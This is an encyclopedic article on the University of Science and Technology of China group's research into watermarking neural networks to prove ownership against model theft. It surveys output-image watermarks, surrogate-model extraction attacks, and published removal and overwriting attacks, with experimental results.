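# Deep model watermarking and ownership protection at the University of Science and Technology of China

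## How neural networks are stolen and how ownership can be shown

Between 2020 and 2024, a research group centred on the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), in Hefei, published methods for watermarking neural networks. Watermarking hides a mark in a network, or in its outputs, so that the owner can later show that a suspect model is a copy. One line of the work puts an invisible mark into every image a network outputs, and a copy trained on those images learns to reproduce the mark. The other makes the accuracy of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, depend on a secret "passport" that the owner keeps.

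This was joint work. Jie Zhang, Weiming Zhang, Nenghai Yu and several co-authors came from USTC's School of Cyber Science and Technology (the 2024 paper prints the name as "Cyber Science and Security"). Dongdong Chen, who shares first authorship with Jie Zhang on both 2020 papers, worked at Microsoft, and Jing Liao at City University of Hong Kong. Gang Hua of Wormpex AI Research joined with the second paper. The main results are in four papers:

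- April 2020, AAAI conference: Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks*, introduced the hidden mark in output images.
- Late 2020, NeurIPS conference: Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection*, presented the passport method.
- March 2021: Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking*, extended the AAAI paper for the journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI).
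- August 2021: Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking*, tied the mark to features of the picture such as edges, so that it would survive cropping and rotation. TPAMI printed a revised version, *Robust Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks via Structure Consistency*, in October 2024.

### Stolen weights and stolen behaviour

Some networks remove the ribs from a chest X-ray while leaving the soft tissue intact. Training one requires pairs of images, with and without ribs, which are expensive to obtain. A person can supply a classifier's label, such as "cat" or "truck", in a second, but here the label is a whole image that has to be right at every pixel, and an ordinary X-ray machine cannot photograph the same chest without its ribs. In the AAAI paper, Zhang and colleagues gave this expense as their reason for thinking that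 image-processing models deserve protection even more than classifiers do. They avoided the expense themselves by running an existing rib-suppression algorithm on 6,100 public X-rays to make the rib-free targets.

A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can use the model with little further work. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) adapts it to the thief's purpose, and pruning (deleting weights that matter little) makes it smaller. Both keep most of the model's ability but alter the file, so a simple comparison with the original won't show that it was copied. Vendors who ship the whole model to customers face the greatest risk. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 190 works, reports that about 60% of model providers use licences or encryption, and that a motivated attacker can still crack the copy.

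An owner who keeps the model on a server and sells access to it has a different problem. A customer can upload X-rays $a'_1, a'_2, \ldots$, save the processed pictures $b'_1, b'_2, \ldots$ that come back, and treat them as the correct answers for training a new network $SM$ until its error is small:

$$\mathcal{L}(SM(a'_i),\, b'_i) \to 0$$

This is the surrogate model attack, also known as model extraction, and $SM$ is the surrogate model. The thief doesn't need to know anything about the structure or weights of the target model $M$, and can use X-rays the owner never had. Rib-free pictures are expensive to produce, but the thief gets them for the service's per-query fee. In the AAAI experiments, each rib-removal surrogate was trained on 3,000 pairs.

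The group's image watermarks address this second kind of theft. Zhang and colleagues argued that in most applications the owner can encrypt the model rather than hand it over in raw form, so only its outputs are exposed. Theft through a surrogate is also harder to prove. Many combinations of structure and weights do the same job equally well, so a lack of resemblance between two model files does not rule out theft.

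### White-box, black-box and box-free verification

White-box verification means reading the mark from inside the suspect model. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a string of bits into the weights of one layer. They average the layer's filters into a single list of numbers $w$. The owner holds a secret matrix $X$, filled with random numbers, and reads bit $j$ of the message by a weighted sum:

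$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ordinary weights the bits would come out more or less at random. So the owner adds a penalty during training and minimises

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w),$$

where $E_0$ is the usual error on the task, $E_R$ is large when the bits differ from the chosen message, and $\lambda$ (0.01 in their experiments) sets the balance. A large network has many solutions that are about equally good, and the penalty steers training towards one that also spells out the message. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a network that classifies small photographs. Its test error was 7.97%, against 8.04% for an unmarked one, and the mark stayed complete after they had deleted 65% of the parameters.

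Black-box verification requires only that the owner can query the suspect model. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) train a classifier to give deliberately wrong labels to a secret set of images, the trigger set, while classifying everything else normally. To check a suspect model, the owner submits the triggers and counts how many of the planted labels it returns. An unrelated model with ten categories would match about one in ten by chance, if it had no bias towards or against the planted labels. The scheme also uses a cryptographic commitment, a value that conceals data but fixes it, so that the owner cannot switch to more convenient triggers later.

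Box-free verification does without the query as well. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of artificial intelligence model watermarking*, treat it as a special case of black-box verification in which the examiner has no access to the model at all and extracts the mark from any sample it has generated. For the rib remover, a few processed X-rays in a rival's sales brochure could be enough. The group's output watermark is of this kind: one network, the embedder $H$, hides the mark in each picture, and another, the extractor $R$, recovers it. (The vocabulary can confuse, because Zhang and colleagues also use "white-box" and "black-box" for what the thief knows about the target model.)

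The group judged that neither earlier method would detect a surrogate of the rib remover. Reading a weight watermark requires the suspect model's weights, which a rival is unlikely to share. Even with the weights, the owner would find no watermark, because the surrogate was trained separately without the penalty $E_R$. The trigger method fails because the thief queries the model with ordinary X-rays, so the planted wrong answers never enter the surrogate's training data. Zhang and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the trigger method "may not work" after retraining. They added that both methods were designed for classification, whereas a rib remover outputs images rather than labels.

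The AAAI paper argues these points but contains no experiment that tests either method against a surrogate. The argument against weight watermarks hardly needs one, but the argument against triggers is weaker, because an owner can place triggers among the query results the thief collects. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) describes DAWN, a scheme by Szyller and colleagues that returns wrong labels for a small share of queries, set at 0.5%. In one test against a known extraction attack, surrogates of three classifiers reproduced 71%, 98% and 100% of the planted labels. Triggers can therefore expose a surrogate of a classifier, but a hospital is unlikely to accept the equivalent for X-rays, where one picture in 200 would be deliberately wrong.

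### Where the surveys place the work

A survey by Li and colleagues, none of whom belongs to the group, separates static watermarks, which an examiner reads from fixed weights, from dynamic ones, which appear in the model's behaviour. It classifies the AAAI method as dynamic, black-box and zero-bit. Zero-bit means that the examiner only checks whether a known mark is present, here possibly an entire logo, and does not read out an unknown message. The survey has no box-free category. It defines black-box verification as relying on specially chosen inputs, which the output watermark does not need, so the 2023 overview's term "box-free" fits better. Jie Zhang, Weiming Zhang and Yu co-wrote that overview.

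Li and colleagues also point out that, in the implementation they describe, the mark is added by a second network, the embedder, which is placed after the protected network and does conventional image watermarking on its outputs. Someone who stole the rib remover's weights without the embedder would therefore have a model whose pictures carry no mark. The survey contrasts this with a method by Wu and colleagues, in which the image network itself embeds the watermark. According to Zhang and colleagues in the 2024 journal paper, that method appeared at about the same time as theirs but did not address surrogates.

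Sun, Yu and colleagues make a broader distinction between watermarking, which changes the model or its outputs, and fingerprinting, which leaves the model unchanged and identifies it by traits it already has, such as the exact boundaries between its categories. Both of the group's lines of research count as watermarking by this distinction.

### Removal and ambiguity attacks

A removal attack tries to erase a watermark while keeping the model, or the image, useful. Adi and colleagues define security against it as a game. The attacker receives the marked model and the public half of the owner's key, and wins by producing a model of about the same accuracy that fails verification. The mark is unremovable if no attacker with limited computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. The definition limits computing time because anyone with enough resources and enough correctly labelled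 data can train a clean model from scratch. A surrogate model attack is similar, but the attacker uses the owner's model to label the training data.

An ambiguity attack leaves the original mark in place and creates a second, rival proof of ownership for the same model. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, showed that this took little time against both earlier methods. For the weight watermark, they froze the network, picked a new 256-bit message and searched for a matrix $X'$ that would extract that message from the existing weights. The search took about 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the model. For triggers, they added faint noise to random images and adjusted it until the network gave their chosen labels, which took about 100 seconds. Neither forgery needed the training data, and both passed verification at 100%, as the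 genuine marks did. After fine-tuning on a different set of categories, the model still recognised 25.0% of the true triggers and 27.8% of the forged ones.

Adi and colleagues' definitions require that an attacker cannot pass verification under the owner's public key, and that nobody can prepare a key in advance that fits models they have never seen. These requirements do not cover the forgery Fan and colleagues describe, in which the attacker examines the finished model and then makes a new key to fit it. Zhang and colleagues designed their passport method to withstand this attack as well as watermark removal.

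### Measuring invisibility and recovery

An output watermark has to be invisible to customers and legible to the owner, and the group measures the two separately. For invisibility it uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With pixel values from 0 to 255,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels of the marked and unmarked pictures. Higher is better. At 40 decibels the typical error is about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, and at 48 it is about one.

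For recovery the measure is normalized correlation (NC). If $\delta$ is the true watermark and $R(b')$ is what the extractor finds in picture $b'$, then

$$\mathrm{NC} = \frac{\langle R(b'), \delta \rangle}{\lVert R(b') \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the images' overall brightness, so a perfect match scores 1. In both the AAAI paper and its journal extension, Zhang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if NC exceeds 0.95, and the success rate is the share of test images that pass. The AAAI test sets held 100 images per task, so each image accounts for one percentage point of the success rate.

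The threshold is less strict than it sounds, because pixel values are never negative and images with little in common can still correlate strongly. Suppose the watermark is a logo on a white background, with black covering a tenth of its area. A completely white image then scores $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$, just below the threshold. A high success rate on a suspect model's pictures is therefore evidence of copying only if the extractor's outputs score below the threshold on pictures from innocent models.

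## Hiding a watermark in every output image

In the AAAI paper, Zhang and colleagues put the same mark in the same place in every output image, but make it too faint to see. They start from the crudest way to mark a model's pictures, which is to print a visible logo on all of them. A surrogate trained on those pictures will learn to print the logo too, because leaving it out would count as an error at every pixel it covers. They hide the mark because a visible logo would spoil the pictures for paying customers, and a thief could paint it out in an image editor.

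### One X-ray through the system

A customer uploads a chest X-ray $a$, and the target model $M$ removes the ribs to give a clean picture $b = M(a)$. The server then passes $b$ to the embedder $H$, which hides a logo $\delta$ in it, and sends the customer only the marked picture $b'$. Embedding the logo takes about five milliseconds for an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

If the customer is a thief, they train a surrogate model $SM$ on the pairs $(a, b')$. Given a new X-ray, the surrogate produces a picture $b''$. The owner obtains $b''$ and runs the extractor $R$ on it. If the surrogate has learned to reproduce the mark, $R$ outputs the logo. For a picture with no mark, $R$ should output a blank image $\delta_0$.

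$H$ works on $M$'s finished pictures, so an owner can attach it to an existing model without retraining. The pictures don't have to come from a network. In the 2021 journal extension, the group also marked the target photographs in an image-enhancement dataset and the outputs of a conventional smoothing algorithm. They trained one type of surrogate on each set, and $R$ recovered the mark from 99% of the surrogates' pictures.

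The watermark can be a whole image, whereas traditional invisible watermarks hold some tens of bits. The group hid logos, a QR code and colour pictures. In the journal tests, the marked X-rays scored between 44.35 and 47.29 decibels against the unmarked ones. In a second task, removing rain streaks from photographs, the marked pictures scored between 40.24 and 42.50. $R$ recovered the mark from all of these pictures, with an average NC of 0.9999, but this is the easy case because the pictures come straight from $H$.

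### What the two networks learn

The group trains $H$ and $R$ together, minimising $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{emd} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{ext}$. The embedding loss keeps the marked picture close to the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{emd} = \lambda_1 \ell_{bs} + \lambda_2 \ell_{vgg} + \lambda_3 \ell_{adv}$$

Here $\ell_{bs}$ is the pixel-by-pixel squared difference between $b'$ and $b$. The perceptual loss $\ell_{vgg}$ compares the two pictures' representations in an early layer of an image-recognition network, which capture texture and edges better than single pixels do. For the adversarial loss $\ell_{adv}$, a third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish marked pictures from clean ones, while $H$ learns to produce marked pictures that the discriminator classifies as clean. All the weights are 1 except $\lambda_3$, which is 0.01.

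The extracting loss $\mathcal{L}_{ext}$ is likewise a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_{wm} &= \sum_{b'} \tfrac{1}{N_c} \lVert R(b') - \delta \rVert^2 \\
\ell_{clean} &= \sum_{a} \tfrac{1}{N_c} \lVert R(a) - \delta_0 \rVert^2 + \sum_{b} \tfrac{1}{N_c} \lVert R(b) - \delta_0 \rVert^2 \\
\ell_{cst} &= \sum_{x,\,y} \lVert R(x) - R(y) \rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

$N_c$ is the number of pixels, and $x$ and $y$ are any two marked pictures. The watermark term $\ell_{wm}$ trains $R$ to draw the logo when the mark is present. $R$ could satisfy this term alone by always drawing the logo, whatever its input. The clean term $\ell_{clean}$ prevents this by requiring a blank for unmarked inputs and outputs. When the group left it out, $R$ found logos in unmarked pictures, with NC values of about 0.91 and 0.92 in the journal paper's example. Both are below the 0.95 threshold, but the margin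 is too small to rely on in an ownership dispute.

The consistency term $\ell_{cst}$ trains $R$ to produce the same output for every marked picture. Without it, the group could recover only a very weak mark from a surrogate's pictures, or none. They explain that the hidden marks then vary from picture to picture, which makes them harder for a surrogate to learn. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the term compares $R$'s outputs rather than the marks $H$ hides. Also, if $R$ reproduced the logo perfectly every time, $\ell_{wm}$ alone would already have brought $\ell_{cst}$ to zero. The evidence for both terms is example pictures rather than success rates.

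Trained this way, $R$ reads the mark perfectly in $H$'s pictures but mostly fails on a surrogate's, which are blurrier and noisier than any it has seen. The group therefore adds an adversarial training stage, which is unrelated to the adversarial loss. To imitate a thief, they train a practice surrogate on marked pictures with a plain squared-error loss and collect its outputs $b''$. They then freeze $H$, which keeps the hidden mark unchanged, and train $R$ further on a mixture of $a$, $b$, $b'$ and $b''$, with the logo as the correct output for both $b'$ and $b''$.

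### Does a surrogate have to learn the mark?

Zhang and colleagues give a short theoretical argument that it does. Suppose that marking a picture means adding a fixed pattern, $b' = b + \delta$. Any network that removes ribs well can then be turned into one that also reproduces the mark, by adding $\delta$ to its output:

$$\mathcal{L}(M(a), b) \to 0 \;\Leftrightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(M'(a),\, b + \delta) \to 0 \quad \text{when } M' = M(a) + \delta$$

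A surrogate that leaves out the pattern has a higher loss than one that includes it. The argument is that training lowers the loss, so a surrogate of any architecture will learn to include the pattern. The group later named the property behind this argument "whole-image consistency".

However, when the group amplified the difference between $b'$ and $b$ tenfold, they saw no trace of the logo and concluded that the trained embedder $H$ does not simply add a fixed pattern. They left open the question of what it hides instead. A separate team, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, partly answered it in *Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* (2023). They examined the average frequency spectra of marked pictures from a paint-transfer network and found grid-like patterns at high frequencies (the finest detail) that were more pronounced than in the network's unmarked pictures.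 They attributed these patterns to the embedder's repeated shrinking and enlarging of the image, and to the act of adding a mark. *High-frequency Matters* (2023) also locates the signal mainly in the high-frequency components, so a mark that is invisible to the eye can still show up in a spectrum.

The argument does survive the loss of the fixed pattern in a weaker form. $H$ following $M$ is itself a network that turns $a$ into $b'$, so a solution with the mark and almost no loss must exist. But that doesn't mean training will find it, and the incentive can be very small. At 47.29 decibels, the difference between a marked and an unmarked X-ray is a mean squared error of about 1.2 on the 0–255 scale. A rib-removal surrogate in the journal paper scored 25.4 decibels, an error of nearly 190. Ignoring the mark completely would thus account for less than 1% of its loss. (Error on the training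 pictures is usually lower than on test pictures, so the true share may be somewhat higher.)

A mark that makes up a small share of the loss can still affect training because it is always the same and keeps pulling the surrogate in one direction. Mistakes about ribs differ from patient to patient and partly cancel out over thousands of images. The mark's share of the loss also varies with the task. For rain removal, the mark is stronger, with an error of about 4.9 at 41.21 decibels, and the surrogates are better. Zhang and colleagues report deraining surrogates at around 32 decibels in the structure-consistency paper, an error of about 41, so the mark makes up roughly 12% of the loss.

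One of the group's comparisons comes close to testing the formula directly. They hid 64 bits with a traditional watermark that actually adds fixed blocks to the picture. A surrogate with the UNet architecture, which passes fine detail directly from its early layers to its late ones, reproduced this mark in 100% of test pictures, while three surrogates with other architectures scored 0%. The group attributed the failures to the traditional extraction algorithm being unable to cope with a surrogate's noisy output. That may be right, but if so, a low loss does not guarantee a legible mark, and the case for the method has to rest on experiment.

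### The surrogate tests

For rib removal, the group trained $H$ and $R$ on 3,000 X-rays and each surrogate on the same number. For deraining, they added synthetic rain to ordinary photographs, using 6,000 for the owner and 6,000 for the thief. In the AAAI paper, all the photographs came from one public collection, PASCAL VOC. In the journal paper, the group took the thief's photographs from another collection, COCO, which is more realistic because a thief would seldom have pictures from the owner's source. The X-rays came from a single dataset in both papers.

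The surrogates had four architectures: a plain stack of convolutional layers (CNet), networks with 9 and 16 residual blocks (Res9 and Res16), and UNet. The group trained all four with squared error, but only UNet with several other losses. The practice surrogate was also a UNet trained with squared error, so in that one case $R$ had been trained against a surrogate with the same architecture and loss.

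The journal paper adds a small classifier, trained alongside $R$ in the adversarial training stage, that decides whether a mark is present. It tolerates noisier extractions than the NC threshold does. Each cell below gives the success rate by NC and then by the classifier.

| Surrogate | Rib removal | Deraining | Rib removal, no adversarial stage | Deraining, no adversarial stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
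| CNet, squared error | 93% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Res9, squared error | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Res16, squared error | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| UNet, squared error | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% or 27% / 88% | 0% / 0% |
| UNet, absolute error | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| UNet, absolute error + adversarial | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
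| UNet, squared error + adversarial | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 44% / 96% | 0% / 0% |
| UNet, perceptual + adversarial | 71% / 94% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 54% |

(The journal paper lists UNet with squared error twice, once among the architectures and once among the losses. Without the adversarial stage the two entries disagree, so they come from different runs or one of them is a misprint.)

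With the adversarial stage, the mark survives in almost every setting, and the weakest result is 71%. The group also varied the size of CNet on the rib task. As its layers grew from 8 channels to 256, the quality of its pictures rose from 20.77 to 23.55 decibels and the NC success rate rose from 3% to 99%. A thief can apparently escape detection by training a smaller network, but the copy is worse. All these surrogates learned from unaltered marked pictures. Random cropping and resizing during training defeat this version of the method, and writing a second watermark over the first defeats it in its default setting.

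The main neural baseline was *HiDDeN*, in which Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder to hide a string of bits in a picture and a decoder to read it back. A layer between them blurs, crops or compresses the picture so that the two networks learn to preserve the message through such changes. *HiDDeN* was designed for altered pictures, not for another network's imitations. The group used it to hide 64 bits in the rib task and recovered nothing from any of the four surrogate architectures, with or without the distortion layer. With the layer, the average NC was only 0.72 on the marked pictures, before any surrogate was involved.

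The comparison somewhat favors the group's method. They describe no adversarial stage for HiDDeN's decoder, and without that stage their own $R$ also scored 0% on nearly every architecture. The tests are therefore stronger evidence for the value of that stage than for the superiority of this embedder. Li and colleagues' survey similarly attributes the success on surrogates mostly to training the extractor on surrogate outputs.

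### What does the extractor recognise?

The adversarial stage changes only $R$, so it cannot put a mark into a surrogate's pictures. Either the pictures already held a faint trace, which $R$ learned to detect, or $R$ learned to recognise something else about them. The second possibility is a concern because every surrogate picture used in training has the logo as its target output, and none comes from a surrogate trained on unmarked pictures. The group suggests that $R$ works on unfamiliar architectures partly because image-generating networks leave similar artefacts. If $R$ relied on those artefacts alone, it would extract the logo from the pictures of an honest competitor's network as readily as from those of a thief's.

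Some results in the AAAI paper count against this, because $R$ recovered the mark from a few surrogates without having been trained on any surrogate's output. Zhang and colleagues report 98% and 100% for two rib-removal surrogates and 100% for one deraining surrogate. All three were trained with an adversarial loss, which pushes a surrogate to imitate fine texture that squared error tends to blur away, so the results are consistent with a mark hidden in the finest detail. The deraining result is less reassuring, because the figure fell from 100% to 0% in the journal paper, where the thief's photographs came from a different collection.

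The stronger evidence comes from an extension the group built to let an owner put a different mark in each release of a model. They trained a single $H$ and $R$ on ten logos, and picture quality fell from 47.76 to 41.87 decibels for one of them. They tested two of the logos against surrogates, and $R$ recovered the right one in 89% to 100% of the pictures. $R$ could not have picked the right logo out of ten using only artefacts common to all networks, so the surrogates must have carried something specific to the mark.

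Neither result gives the rate of false accusations. In the structure-consistency paper, Zhang and colleagues report a rate of zero for this method in every setting, but they don't specify which unmarked pictures they tested. The most important test would use pictures from a rival network trained honestly for the same task. Later researchers have generally treated the positive result as settled. *Decoder Gradient Shield* (2025), a paper on defending box-free watermarks, cites extraction from surrogate outputs as verified before turning to other attacks.

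### Moving the mark inside the model

A separate embedder $H$ is easy to attach, but it doesn't protect against a thief who takes only $M$'s weights. The group therefore trained $M$ itself to embed the watermark while performing its task, adding the extracting loss to the ordinary task loss. They call the result a self-watermarked model.

In an early attempt in the AAAI paper, the combined rib remover scored 24.49 decibels, against 25.81 for one that hides no mark, or about a third more squared error. The journal version did better on deraining, at 32.13 decibels against 32.49, or about 9% more squared error. $R$, again with the adversarial stage, recovered the mark from 100% of the pictures in every surrogate setting. The owner has to control the model's training, so the combined version can't be used for a model that already exists.

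Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Watermarking Neural Networks with Watermarked Images*, train the image network together with an extractor for the same reason. They tried this on five tasks, including colourising photographs and sharpening low-resolution ones. Their marked pictures differed more from the unmarked ones than the group's did. Their examples scored from 0.72 to 0.98 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical pictures score 1, against 0.98 or 0.99 for $H$. But Wu and colleagues compared the outputs of two separately trained networks, which would differ a little even without a mark, whereas the group compared the same picture before and after marking.

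The two methods also defend against different threats. Wu and colleagues were concerned with a company that steals a model and sells access to it. They trained their extractor to withstand cropping and noise, while the group trained theirs to read the mark in the outputs of surrogate models. Wu and colleagues also added a secret key, which their extractor takes as input along with the image. One term of the loss trains the extractor to output a blank if the key is wrong, even by a few bits. The group's $R$ has no key, so anyone who obtains a copy can read the mark and check whether an attempt to erase it has worked.

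## Attacks on the output watermark and the group's repairs

A real thief, unlike the one in the group's first surrogate tests, has reason to alter the marked pictures before training on them. Random cropping and rotation are routine when training image networks, and a thief who suspects a hidden mark can try to remove it or write another one over it.

### Cropping and rotation

Engineers often crop, flip, rotate and resize training pictures at random to get more variety out of the same data, a practice known as data augmentation. A thief who does this applies the same change $T_i$ to the $i$-th X-ray and to the marked picture that came back for it. Suppose again that the mark is a fixed pattern $\delta$ added to the clean picture $b_i$. If the change is linear, then

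$$T_i(b_i + \delta) = T_i(b_i) + T_i(\delta)$$

The first term still follows from the input, since a surrogate that receives a rotated X-ray can learn to produce the rotated rib-free version. The second term, the mark, now lies in a different place in every picture, and a cropped X-ray doesn't show where the crop was taken. The output that minimizes squared error is therefore the average of all the displaced marks, which is little more than a faint blur. In the structure-consistency paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the surrogate treats the mark as noise and ignores it.

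Their deraining tests gave the same result. With augmentation, $R$ recovered the older mark from 0% of the surrogates' pictures, whatever the architecture or loss. The rate stayed at zero when they put the same random changes between $H$ and $R$ during training, and when they replaced the logo with a small pattern repeated across the picture. The repeated pattern failed because cropping shifts the repeats and rotation turns them. A single flat colour over the whole picture would survive any crop, but $R$ could then learn to output that colour for every input, marked or not, so finding it would prove nothing.

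The group's repair keeps the flat colour but confines it to features of the picture. A standard algorithm traces the edges in $b$, and the owner's message determines a colour. The watermark is the traced edges in that colour on a white background, and $H$ hides this image in $b$. The edges turn and shift with the picture, so a surrogate can infer from its input where the coloured lines belong. To read the message in a suspect picture, the owner runs $R$ on it, finds the picture's edges, averages the colour along them in $R$'s output and converts that average back into the message. For a third task, turning photographs of faces into pencil portraits, the group coloured the eyes instead of the edges.

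The message is now much smaller than a logo. If neighbouring codes are $t$ levels apart in each of the three colour channels, the number of codes $n$ and the number of bits are

$$n = \left(\frac{255}{t}\right)^3, \qquad \text{bits} = \lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor$$

The group accepts an error of up to 10 levels in either direction, so $t$ is 20. That gives $12.75^3 \approx 2{,}073$ codes, or 11 bits, which is enough to number customers or releases of a model. A tolerance of 5 levels allows 14 bits, but it lowered the success rate from 100% to 96%.

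The table gives the success rates against surrogates trained with augmentation. UNet is the architecture in every row that does not name another.

| Surrogate | Deraining | Rib removal | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNet, squared error | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| Res9, squared error | 97% | 92% | 98% |
| Res16, squared error | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| Squared error | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Absolute error | 99% | 100% | 100% |
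| Absolute error + adversarial | 97% | 81% | 99% |
| Squared error + adversarial | 96% | 88% | 93% |
| Perceptual | 57% | 71% | 29% |
| Perceptual + adversarial | 97% | 62% | 13% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures for portraits to the surrogate models, which produced bad portraits when trained with a perceptual loss. They don't give the same explanation for the 57% in deraining.

All these results depend on the adversarial training stage. Without it, the deraining rates with augmentation were between 0% and 2%. But when the thief used no augmentation, $R$ could read the new mark without that stage in 45% to 99% of the pictures from most surrogates, while the rate for the older mark was mostly zero. This is better evidence that surrogates really learn the mark than the older method's few successes without adversarial training.

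The marked deraining pictures scored 37.86 decibels, against 39.98 for the older method, which means about 60% more squared error. Training took 81 hours instead of 33, partly because the group had to introduce the random changes one at a time. When it trained with all of them from the start, the colours of the marked pictures drifted badly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested thieves who try to remove the mark. In one attack, the thief has some unmarked pictures and trains the surrogate against a second network that distinguishes marked pictures from unmarked ones. This cut the success rate to 43%, but the surrogate's quality fell from 32.02 to 28.9 decibels, roughly doubling the squared error. Making half the training data clean pairs that the thief had labelled independently cut the rate to 68% without reducing quality. Pruning 30% of the surrogate's parameters cut the rate to 6%, with quality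 at 28.41 decibels. The group raised the rate after pruning to 86% by accepting colour errors of up to 25 levels instead of 10.

That looser threshold weakens the evidence. Codes would have to be 50 levels apart, which leaves $5.1^3 \approx 133$ of them, or 7 bits. An examiner who relaxes the threshold after a failed test also needs to know how often the relaxed test passes pictures that should fail. The group's reported false-positive rate of zero comes from its main deraining tests, which used the stricter threshold.

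Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023) handle this problem more rigorously in *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*. They train generative adversarial networks (GANs), which create images, to put a string of bits into each image. Bits read from an unrelated image should match the owner's about half the time, so the examiner can calculate in advance how many matches to require. With 100 bits, requiring 74 matches keeps the chance of a false match to about one in a million. With 11 bits, even a perfect match would happen by chance once in 2,048 unrelated pictures, if the colours were random. An owner can test many pictures, but one network's errors are likely to repeat across them, so the matches are not independent evidence.

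Fei and colleagues also add random noise to the network's weights during training so that the watermark survives small weight changes, such as those from pruning or fine-tuning. They say that papers on box-free watermarks have rarely tested such attacks.

### Writing a second mark over the first

A thief can run the marked pictures through their own embedder before training the surrogate. In the 2021 journal paper, Zhang and colleagues tried this on the rib remover with three overwriting marks. The success rate measured by NC fell from 100% to 0% for all three. The more tolerant classifier detected the original mark in 100%, 36% and 0% of the pictures, respectively.

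Their defense resembles the adversarial training stage. They trained their own overwriter on ninety images and placed it between $H$ and $R$ during training. They trained $R$ to recover the original logo from overwritten pictures and to return a blank image for pictures that carried only the overwriter's mark. The NC rates against the same three marks, none of which was among the ninety training images, rose to 100%, 100% and 99%.

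Zhang and colleagues call overwriting a double-edged sword because it also harms the surrogate, though by their own figures the harm is slight (25.05 to 25.34 decibels, against 25.40 without overwriting). They acknowledge more openly that the thief's extractor will find the thief's mark in the same pictures, so both parties can produce a logo. Retraining $R$ does not solve this problem. The group leaves the dispute to a "watermarking protocol", meaning rules agreed outside the network for deciding between two claims.

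Huajie Chen and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney and the City University of Macau ran a more thorough test in *High-frequency Matters*. They reproduced the AAAI method on deraining and on a second task, turning photographs into 8-bit-style art, and recovered the mark from 100% of the surrogates' pictures. They then trained an overwriter on general photographs and applied it to the marked pictures. From surrogates trained on the overwritten pictures, they recovered the original mark in 0% to 10% of cases. In deraining, overwriting lowered the pictures' score from 30.49 to 27.24 decibels. Chen and colleagues describe the loss as negligible to the eye, though the squared error roughly doubled.

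They also found a fault that could lead to false accusations. After the adversarial stage, $R$ extracted a somewhat degraded version of the owner's logo from pictures that only the overwriter had marked. It had learned to respond to any hidden image, not just the owner's. To fix this, they trained another surrogate on unmarked pictures and added its outputs to $R$'s training data, with a blank image as the correct answer. They report that this solved the problem, but they illustrate the fault with an example and don't report how often it occurred before or after the fix.

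As a defence, Chen and colleagues trained the overwriter and the watermarking networks against each other, and added a loss that penalises differences between the frequency spectra of marked and clean pictures. In both tasks, $R$ then recovered the mark from 100% of the pictures made by surrogates trained on overwritten data. The quality of the marked pictures also improved, from 30.49 to 34.07 decibels in deraining.

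The defence still leaves the mark in the picture's finest detail, which is a weakness. When Chen and colleagues applied a low-pass filter, which smooths away fine detail, to 1,000 pictures marked by the original method, $R$ recovered nothing, although the pictures looked almost unchanged. They expect that filtering could also cripple the defended version, with a greater loss of picture quality, and suggest hiding the mark in the coarser parts of the picture instead.

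### Compression and removal

In *Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks* (2024), An, Hua and colleagues tested the 2021 journal method, using the group's code, and their own version of the method by Wu and colleagues. After JPEG compression alone, the group's extractor recovered the mark from none of the pictures at any quality setting from 50% to 90%, whereas the mark of Wu and colleagues survived in all of them at 80% and 90%. Random noise that left the pictures at 31.8 decibels cut the group's success rate to 40%.

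An and colleagues suggest that the group had medical images in mind, which people do not normally degrade in this way. But the owner would want to check the pictures on a rival's website, and these are very often JPEGs. An obvious thing to try would be training the two networks with a compression step between them, as *HiDDeN* did in 2018. An and colleagues tested the extractor without this training.

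They then trained networks to remove the mark, under two assumptions about what the thief can access. In the first, the owner offers the extractor as a public service so that anyone can check a picture, and the thief uses its answers to guide the training. This removed the mark from 100% of the pictures, at 34.81 decibels for the group's method. The thief could even replace the owner's logo with another that the owner's extractor would read out. The drawback is that a single training step can take hundreds of queries.

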